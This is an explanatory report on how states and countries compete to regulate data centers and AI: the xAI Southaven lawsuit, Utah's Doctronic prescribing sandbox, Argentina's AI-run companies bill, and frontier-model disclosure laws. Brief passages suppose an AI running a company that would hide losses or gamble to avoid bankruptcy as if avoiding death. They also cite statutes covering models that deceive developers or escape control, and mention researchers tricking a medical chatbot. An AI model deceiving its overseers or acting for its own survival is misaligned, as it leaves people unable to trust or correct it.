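The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, which gives residents a remedy when their state does not act. In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked the court to let it join the NAACP's case and then dismiss it. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that Reeves and the Pentagon's chief AI officer supported dismissal. The Pentagon official argued that the armed forces rely on Grok and that losing power at the data center would harm national security.

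Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the EPA's head could join the case but that the government could not end it on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On October 30 she rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case (Ireland, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, 2026). She found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved plan, which undermines the state's main reason for not requiring a permit (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, and the turbines can keep running in the meantime.

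Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Federal rules define a turbine as stationary if it does not move while it is running, even if it sits on a vehicle.

The federal position may change, however. In a January rule, EPA (2026) created a separate category for stationary turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months. The rule also exempts portable turbines, but companies cannot use the exemption until the agency writes emission standards for those turbines, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*. The law firm Clark Hill says portable turbines will no longer need a permit before construction if the agency classifies them as mobile sources.

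Economists usually propose a national minimum standard when states regulate too loosely. In Southaven a national standard already existed, but the state did not apply it and the federal government tried to stop private citizens from enforcing it.

### States withdraw their offers

By the spring of 2026, many states were reconsidering their tax breaks. Plautz and Tomich report that 38 states offered incentives and that legislators in at least 28 of them had weighed bills to end or shrink them. Far fewer changed the law. CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), from a think tank that opposes the subsidies, counts eight states that passed limits and 17 where bills failed. Only Maine repealed all its subsidies. Governors then acted on their own in several other states. The main changes, as described by CBPP, Leddy (2026), in *States diverge on data center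 tax incentives*, MultiState (2026) and GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), are these:

| State | Change in 2026 | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | No subsidies for data centers that open from August 1 | Legislature |
| Arizona | No new applications for the sales-tax exemption until mid-2029 | Legislature |
| Washington | No exemption for replacement equipment in urban data centers | Legislature |
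| Nebraska | Narrower sales-tax exemption; no access to the main business incentives | Legislature and governor |
| Illinois, Ohio, Massachusetts | Pause on new incentives | Governors |
| Virginia | Exemption kept, but a new tax on data centers' electricity | Legislature |
| New York | One-year halt on new data centers of 50 megawatts or more | Governor |
| Texas | Pledge to seek repeal of the exemption in 2027 | Governor |

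Governor Kathy Hochul's order of July 14 stops the construction of large data centers in New York for a year, while the other states only made them more expensive. During the pause, officials will study the environmental effects and write consistent standards for new projects. Data centers below 50 megawatts can go ahead, but many of those built for AI are far larger, and some new buildings in Virginia draw more than 200 megawatts. Hochul also wants to repeal the sales-tax exemption for large data centers.

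The Texas pledge may matter more because Texas has the country's second-largest concentration of data centers. Governor Greg Abbott has told regulators to make data centers pay for their own grid connections, and he wants legislators to repeal the exemption when they meet in 2027. He has not proposed halting construction.

Virginia's compromise leaves most of the subsidy in place. The state now charges data centers 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a 50-megawatt facility running at full power would pay about $4.8 million a year. The state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year. Even at that cap, the tax recovers less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal year 2025.

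Some states are still competing for data centers. Kentucky created a tax exemption in 2024 and widened it in 2025, and a tax lawyer there told Leddy that dozens of data centers were coming. In April, Maine's governor vetoed a halt on data center construction, citing jobs at a former mill. In Indiana, technology companies lobbied successfully to weaken a bill that would have made data centers share 1 percent of their tax savings with the places that host them.

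### Why voters turned against data centers

Residents could see that most of the construction workers leave after a year or two, while the buildings, the noise and the demand for electricity remain. JLARC found in 2024 that data centers were paying the full cost of their power, but it expected their growth to add between $14 and $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040. In a poll cited by GMU CARE, the share of Virginians comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026.

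Because much of this harm falls on voters in the host state, its politicians have a reason to be strict, as in the two-state example. But some of the harm crosses state borders. Virginia shares a regional grid with several other states, so a data center in one state can raise wholesale power prices in the others.

States had also gained bargaining power. They had designed many of their exemptions when the industry was much smaller and each state feared losing projects. By 2026 developers were struggling to find enough land and power. A state with more applications than its grid can handle loses little when one company leaves, and may welcome the delay.

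Both arguments apply less well to the risks of an AI model. A dangerous model doesn't raise the electricity bills of people living near the servers, and they may never learn what the company is training there. Local opposition can therefore lead states to tighten their rules on data centers but not on AI safety.

### Do projects simply move elsewhere?

The industry warns that developers will go elsewhere if states withdraw their incentives. In Colorado, critics of a bill that would have required new data centers to use renewable energy predicted that the centers would go to Wyoming. A rival Colorado bill offered tax breaks instead. Both bills had stalled by late April.

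Most of the American changes took effect in July 2026 or later, so there is little evidence yet on where projects have gone. There is some evidence from Virginia, where some developers moved to counties farther south as land became scarce and local rules tightened in Northern Virginia. But Loudoun and Prince William, the established centers, were still getting most of the growth in their region in 2024.

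In 2019, when data centers were using about 7 percent of Singapore's electricity, the government stopped approving new ones. It began accepting applications again in 2022 under strict efficiency rules, and in 2023 it chose four projects with a combined capacity of about 80 megawatts. Meanwhile, the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, became one of the fastest-growing data center markets in the world. By industry counts, its capacity rose from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to well over 1,000 by 2024, including planned projects that were not yet finished.

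Singapore's pause clearly sent some business to Johor, which could serve Singapore's customers with almost no delay. But the pause cannot explain all of Johor's growth, much of which came after Singapore had started approving projects again. Johor also had cheaper land and power, and the AI boom created demand that Singapore could not have met under any rules.

Johor became more selective soon after data centers moved there, rather than loosening its rules further. In 2024 it set up a committee to vet projects, and within months the committee had turned down roughly three in ten applications, mainly because of concerns about water and electricity. Other countries may still welcome data centers, and Argentina is among those offering incentives.

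### Whether the host can regulate the model

A state or country that hosts a data center can refuse planning permission, limit pollution, restrict water use or tax electricity. These powers can slow a developer down, which is why the Pentagon worried about Southaven. But they don't let the host decide whether the company must test a model for dangerous abilities or when it may release one.

Grok runs in data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and some of their power comes from Mississippi. According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI is a Nevada corporation with its main office in California, and the subsidiary that owns the turbines is a Wyoming company based in Texas. Officials in Tennessee and Mississippi argued about the turbines' trailers and nitrogen oxide emissions, and the outcome will not affect how xAI tests Grok unless the company runs short of power.

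Virginia already requires jobs and investment in return for its data center tax exemption, and some states require clean energy. A state could also require any developer training a frontier model in a subsidized data center to evaluate the model before release and publish the results. It could also pass a law covering all training within its borders. Both rules would depend on where the model is trained, so a developer could avoid them by training in another state. The subsidy condition would also bind only companies that wanted the subsidy.

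A finished model is even easier to move because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are files that a company can copy to another data center without moving any hardware. Engineers can also test the model from another state or country. A rule tied to the computers' location would also be hard to apply to a model that a company trains at several sites at once.

Market-access rules don't have most of these problems, because they depend on where a company offers the model. American states have some room to write them. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, covered frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state. A developer with customers in New York could not avoid such a law by keeping its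 servers in Virginia.

The location of the computers matters more for internal use, because market-access rules don't cover it and legal authority has to rest on where the company, its staff or its computers are. National governments have more power here than states do. The United States, for example, now requires licenses for some advanced chips that Chinese companies use remotely. An American state that hosts the servers could claim authority over what happens on them, but the company can move its next training run elsewhere.

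## Utah and Argentina: offers of lighter rules for AI

Utah and Argentina have offered lighter rules for AI itself, whereas states competing for data centers offer subsidies that leave a company's duties over its AI unchanged. Utah suspends particular state rules for one product at a time and collects data on what happens. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has promised to keep AI unregulated. He has also asked the country's Congress to allow companies run by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

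Utah's program is a regulatory sandbox. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to Mark Walport, then Britain's chief scientific adviser, who modeled it on clinical drug trials. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox in 2016. A sandbox's results can help a regulator decide whether to change a rule for everyone.

### How Utah suspends a rule

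Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive state requirements for AI companies in any industry. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the program is for products without a good legal path under state law, either because the law is unclear or because it forbids something legislators never meant to block. The office's earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

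A company applies for regulatory relief with a plan for using its product safely. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviews the plan and then sends it to outside experts, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The company must also provide a demonstration version that officials can try to break, a list of the attacks it has tried itself, and its insurance policy. The two sides then negotiate the terms of an agreement. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, the state can end an agreement at any time, and the company must still obey every law that the agreement does not expressly adjust.

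### An AI that renews prescriptions

The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a New York startup that offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors. Doctronic proposed letting its AI renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The company argued that doctors often approve such renewals without speaking to the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas.

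Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026. The office published the text as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. Normally only a licensed practitioner can authorize a prescription renewal, but Utah's licensing division promised not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI do so. The division also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal for a patient the doctor has never dealt with. The agreement also relaxes some telehealth rules, including a duty to give patients their medical records.

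Federal law, privacy law and patients' right to sue all stay in force. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Doctronic checks a record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, in case a doctor has since changed the prescription.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
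4. If the answers fit its guidelines, the AI approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The AI cannot start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan. Its list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as birth control. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

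Doctors' supervision loosens over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. After that, doctors check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agreed with the AI. It must also report any harm it learns of.

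These numbers are too small for the pilot to rule out rare mistakes. If reviewers find no serious error in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. That limit is 1.2 percent for 250 patients with one renewal each and 0.24 percent for all 1,250. The founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of people in Utah could use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 patients, an error rate of 0.24 percent would mean 48 serious errors.

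Checking fewer cases in the second phase would weaken the evidence. Fierce Healthcare reported in August 2026 that doctors would check only 10 percent of cases in that phase, although the agreement requires them to check every one. They would then have reviewed about 350 patients' renewals instead of 1,250, and the upper limit would be about 0.9 percent. The office's director can amend the review plan in writing after consulting the licensing division.

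### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes results the state published in May from the pilot's first five months. For every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other six or so. A second doctor reviewed those, leaving only about two renewals that neither doctor found appropriate. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in about nine of the 28 cases it passed to a doctor.

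The AI made few recommendations that both doctors rejected, and it often disagreed with doctors because it was too cautious. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The results also measure agreement between the AI and doctors rather than patients' health, so if both made the same error, it would count as a success.

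State officials had earlier said that Doctronic's AI matched doctors in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's application contains a similar figure, from a study that its founders helped write. Across 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2 percent of the time, but its first choice of diagnosis matched only 81 percent. The pilot's 91 percent is more relevant here because it comes from actual renewals.

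About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In August the pilot was still in its first phase, so the AI had not yet renewed a prescription in Utah without a doctor's prior approval, and the state had mostly learned how it performs as a doctor's assistant.

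Security researchers manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice, Axios reported in *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The researchers did not test the Utah version. Doctronic replied that the Utah pilot strictly limits which drugs are eligible and excludes controlled substances, whatever the chatbot writes.

### Doctors object after the launch

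Utah's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory.

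Doctors have a professional interest in keeping control of prescribing, but the state acted on some of their concerns. Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's health records. A record of dispensed drugs does not show whether a patient's kidneys have begun to fail or a hospital has stopped a drug. The office acknowledged that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It still recommended asking patients for their records without requiring them, because many patients have no regular doctor and a strict rule could exclude the people the pilot is most likely to help.

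The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding safeguards for several others. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. They and patients taking the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone would also need current laboratory results on file. But the original list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The outside experts who checked it before launch had removed several risky drugs but left these in. The office credited public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards with raising the concerns, so consulting the boards earlier might have prevented the problem.

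Doctronic's agreement with the state preserved patients' right to sue, but the office also found that the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to Medical Economics (2026).

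In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, Utah officials reported clearer liability terms, stricter requirements on health records and the removal of one drug. The state made these corrections before the AI was working alone because it had a contract to amend and monthly data to examine. Arizona had no such contract or data when Uber was testing in Tempe.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

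Utah has since gone further. In September 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI writes first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes. The AI studies photos of the patient's face and chooses from a set of approved treatments. Its supervision follows the same pattern as Doctronic's:

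| Doctors' role | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Daily, for 500 patients |
| Check a sample | 5–10 percent, monthly | Weekly |

Choosing a first treatment usually takes more judgment than renewing an old one, but Nolla's doctors will approve prescriptions in advance for fewer patients. The lower number is defensible because acne creams are much less dangerous than blood thinners. But at last report, Utah's first prescription pilot had not finished its first phase when the state approved this new kind of prescribing. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who now sits on Utah's advisory group, had warned about "scope creep", in which an AI system gains new functions with less scrutiny than it first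 received.

Utah seems to be adding outside scrutiny as the program grows. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that evaluators from outside the state government would assess the October pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The office has also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

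A state waiver cannot suspend federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA approval. The agency has signaled it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Companies in Utah therefore depend on the FDA's restraint as well as the state's waiver, and the FDA could later decide to intervene.

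### Have other states copied Utah?

Doctronic's founders said they chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox", so the company's choice was regulatory arbitrage. But the waiver applies only to prescriptions for Utah residents. Doctronic needs permission in each state where it wants its AI to renew prescriptions, whereas Uber could test its cars in Arizona and later use the software anywhere. Most of the harm from a bad renewal falls on patients in Utah, which gives the state a reason to supervise the AI closely.

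Utah gains few jobs or taxes from Doctronic, which is based in New York. Officials hope the program will shorten waits in rural areas, provide data for future laws, and give the state influence. The Utah Department of Commerce's press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), described the program as an "emerging model".

Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and Fierce Healthcare reports that Texas and Wyoming have programs similar to Utah's. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) also lists Delaware among the states with active sandboxes. But there is no sign that any of them has waived its prescribing rules to win Doctronic away from Utah. Another state would have little reason to do so, because software can serve patients in both states at once. States that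 want the program can also wait for Utah's results before copying it.

Texas has set somewhat looser terms. Its sandbox took effect on January 1, 2026, as part of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The Department of Information Resources can admit a company for up to 36 months, three times the length of Doctronic's first term, and participants report every quarter instead of every month. During the test, the attorney general cannot pursue a company for breaking a law the state has waived. The department cannot waive the act's own prohibitions, such as its ban on AI intended to encourage self-harm. Texas passed the act a year after Utah created its office, and legislators may have been competing with Utah or borrowing an idea.

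### Choosing among the EU's sandboxes

The EU's AI Act, which sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems, also requires member states to set up AI sandboxes, originally by August 2026. Ahern warns that companies may practice "sandbox arbitrage" by applying wherever the regulator reads the act most leniently. Some governments have a reason to be lenient, because they hope that opening a sandbox early will attract AI companies. Studies have found that financial sandboxes tend to coincide with more venture investment.

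Unlike Utah's office, these sandboxes cannot relax the law during a test, so countries would compete through advice and interpretation. One country's lenient reading could still have wide effects, because a company that has met the act's requirements there can sell its product throughout the EU. People in the other countries therefore bear part of the risk. In the two-state example, competition is most likely to weaken rules when outsiders share the risk in this way.

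Ahern was describing a possible problem in June 2025, when governments were still preparing their sandboxes. She adds that companies might stay away because they would have to share confidential information with a regulator, and completing the sandbox does not create a legal presumption that a product complies with the act. A company with so little to gain may not bother to look for the most lenient country. Ahern recommends common guidance from the European Commission and the AI Board, on which every member state sits, to reduce the differences that make arbitrage worthwhile.

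### Argentina's open invitation

Milei has made a much broader offer. In May 2026 his government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's 1972 corporations law. On June 4 he and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, promoted the plan in the Financial Times. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026) quotes them telling the world's technology companies, "We are open for business."

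Argentina's government would keep AI unregulated, create the "non-human corporation", a company operated by AI agents or robots, and offer companies low taxes and a choice of which jurisdiction's law applies to them. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *A robot oasis and billionaire’s playground in Argentina?* (2026), Milei wants to follow Ireland, which designed its rules to attract foreign companies. The technology writer Maximiliano Firtman pointed out that the bill itself contains no tax cut. A separate package would guarantee favorable taxes for 30 years on investments above $1 billion, including data centers.

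The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan in the same newspaper, and Milei answered him in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026). Milei argued that a company has legal status so that it can own assets and answer for what it does. If AI-run businesses are riskier than others, the people they harm have even more need for identifiable assets to claim against. He added that humans exploit loopholes too, and that nobody abolished the corporation after the Enron fraud. An AI-run company would face the same penalties as any other, and a court could dissolve it.

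Harari had argued that the threat of prison deters human executives but cannot deter an AI. He had also suggested that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, which would do everything it could to avoid going bankrupt. Milei replied that such an AI would have more to lose than a human executive and would probably take fewer risks. He also expected AI to make it easier to start a business, producing many small companies instead of a few dominant ones.

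Milei's best argument is the one about assets, but it works only if the company has enough to cover the harm it causes. If an AI-run company with $10,000 caused $1 million of harm, its victims would recover 1% of their losses, and whoever set it up could start another. In his reply, Milei doesn't mention minimum capital or compulsory insurance. His argument about bankruptcy is weaker, because human executives who fear bankruptcy sometimes hide losses or gamble with what remains, and an AI trying to keep its company solvent might do the same.

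Firtman doubts that the new category is necessary. He argues that companies are already legal persons and that AI agents have no will of their own, so an AI-run company would mostly hide the people behind it. He also found the bill unclear about disclosing who ultimately benefits from a company. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

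### What the draft still requires of people

The bill is less radical than the article. In its most autonomous format, a company could have no human shareholders but would still need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). A human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed. Companies subject to anti-money-laundering rules would also need a human compliance officer, and a director who configures or supervises an AI system would remain responsible for what it does.

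These provisions meet some of Harari's objections, but perhaps only for a short time. The promoter's unlimited liability covers the company's formation, but the most serious harm might come years later from decisions that no person made or understood. Enforcement could then depend on showing that a director had configured or supervised the system badly.

The bill was before Congress in early July 2026. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026) predicted that it would be difficult to pass because Congress is divided. OpenAI and an Argentine partner have announced a data center project in Patagonia worth up to $25 billion, and the software company Salesforce plans to invest $500 million in Argentina over five years. These plans are for buildings and business investment, and no frontier developer is known to have moved the development, testing or release of its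 models to Argentina.

### What the offers are worth to companies that sell abroad

Utah's waiver is narrow, but good results could help Doctronic persuade regulators in Arizona or at the FDA, much as a company can use an Australian trial in an American drug application. The evidence would need to be stronger than the first five months of data, with independent reviewers and a period in which the AI works without prior approval. The waiver is less useful to a frontier developer, which does not need a prescribing license to train or test a model.

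Argentina's promise would produce no comparable evidence. It comes with no monthly reports, patient limits or end date, so the government might learn of a problem only after it had harmed the public. The promise is also harder for companies to rely on than a one-year contract, because a later president or Congress could regulate AI after a company had moved. The tax package, however, guarantees its terms for 30 years.

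A developer that moved to Buenos Aires would gain little on models meant for Europe or the United States, because it would still have to follow the AI Act or American rules to offer them there. Argentina's offer is more useful for work that market-access rules do not cover, such as internal use or early tests. But moving researchers and computing hardware would be expensive, and even for this work developers would gain only if their home governments were much stricter. In the spring of 2026, President Trump signed an order asking the largest AI companies to submit new models for cybersecurity testing. Argentina would become more attractive if such requests became binding.

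The offer may be more useful to small AI-run companies than to frontier developers. An agent could register a company in Buenos Aires and sell services online to people in other countries, who would bear most of any harm. Those countries' governments could still enforce their own laws against the company, but it might have few assets and no one to prosecute.

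## Frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois

Utah and Argentina offered lighter rules to companies based elsewhere, whereas California had to worry about keeping the companies it already had. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area. When state legislators proposed safety rules for frontier models in 2024, opponents warned that the industry would leave.

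### SB 1047 and the warnings of departure

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required a developer to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down completely before training began. The developer then had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and testing. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours.

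A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and the startup investor Y Combinator warned that it could damage the state's technology economy. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California told Governor Gavin Newsom that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state.

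Kwon predicted in his letter that people would leave California, but did not say that OpenAI would. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving out. He added that the industry had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and been wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed talk of moving headquarters as theater and negotiating leverage. By then legislators had adopted several amendments Anthropic had requested, and the company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

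Wiener's answer works against the threat to move an office, but a developer could still have escaped the bill by leaving the state and refusing to serve Californians. It would have lost access to a very large market. SB 1047 gave companies more reason to consider this than any of the laws that followed, because it would have banned some releases and imposed penalties that grew with the size of the model.

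Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not give the fear of losing them as a reason. Earlier that month, however, he had worried publicly about the bill's chilling effect and the state's competitiveness. The warnings may have influenced him, but since he vetoed the bill, nobody found out whether they were bluffs.

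### Three laws built on disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a new approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the dispute over SB 1047 helped shift state legislators' focus from liability to transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, passed the state senate 37 to 0, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

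New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law on July 6, 2026.

The statutes share many definitions, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) show. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

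The laws deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

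A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, and must then follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes the risk assessments and outside evaluators' part in them. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, including a basic report on each release and the reporting of serious incidents. The main differences between the laws are these:

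| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
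| Whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wording that limits the law to activity in the state | None | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Only in the duty to file a disclosure statement |

The reporting deadlines apply to fewer events than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. In California and Illinois, the term covers loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, if it leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If a model broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, its developer might have nothing to report.

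The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that just meets the threshold for being large. SB 1047's maximum fine for the cheapest model it covered was ten times as high.

New York and Illinois come closest to requiring permission. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Illinois has nearly the same rule, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day a statement is missing. But the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and officials do not use it to decide whether a model is safe. None of the three laws lets the state block a dangerous release.

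### What a developer would gain by moving

A developer in San Francisco that sells its models nationwide could try to escape SB 53 by moving its offices, training runs or model releases out of California.

Moving a developer's offices out of California would achieve little. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, not by where it is based. If the developer moved to Austin and kept selling to Californians, the state would still expect its framework and its reports. Cooley points out that California's courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state, so a developer with no staff in California could argue that the state has no authority to supervise what happens inside its Texas offices. Its employees there might also lose SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. But moving is expensive. If it cost $50,000 per employee, relocating 1,000 people would cost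 as much as 50 maximum fines.

Moving the training runs would achieve even less. Companies already train models far from their headquarters, as xAI does in Memphis, and SB 53 counts computing operations wherever they take place. New York's law also applies to any frontier model offered in the state, wherever the company trained it.

A company based in San Francisco might still be covered by California's law even if it withheld a model from Californians. It must publish a report when it makes a new model available to a third party, and the statute does not require that third party to be in California. To be reasonably sure of avoiding the law, the developer would have to leave the state and also refuse customers there. It would still face similar laws in New York and Illinois. State legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to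 Dougherty (2026). A developer with $10 billion in annual American sales, spread in the same way, would give up about $4 billion a year to avoid all three laws.

Giving up customers to avoid the law would save a company fairly little work. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law makes those promises enforceable, and a company might dislike that legal exposure more than the paperwork, but avoiding it would hardly justify losing 40 percent of its customers.

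In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned that China could benefit from regulatory arbitrage created by American states' separate AI laws. Abiri quotes the submission's description of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". But the duties these laws attach to a release mostly work as market-access rules, so a Chinese company that offered a frontier model in California would have to meet them too, although the state might struggle to collect a fine. The laws could favor Chinese developers in work that never reaches American customers, but the extra burden on American companies for that work is mostly paperwork.

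### Did anyone leave?

No frontier developer is known to have left California or withheld a model from any of the three states because of these laws. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X from California to Texas, but he blamed a state law about transgender pupils. He supported SB 1047 a month later.

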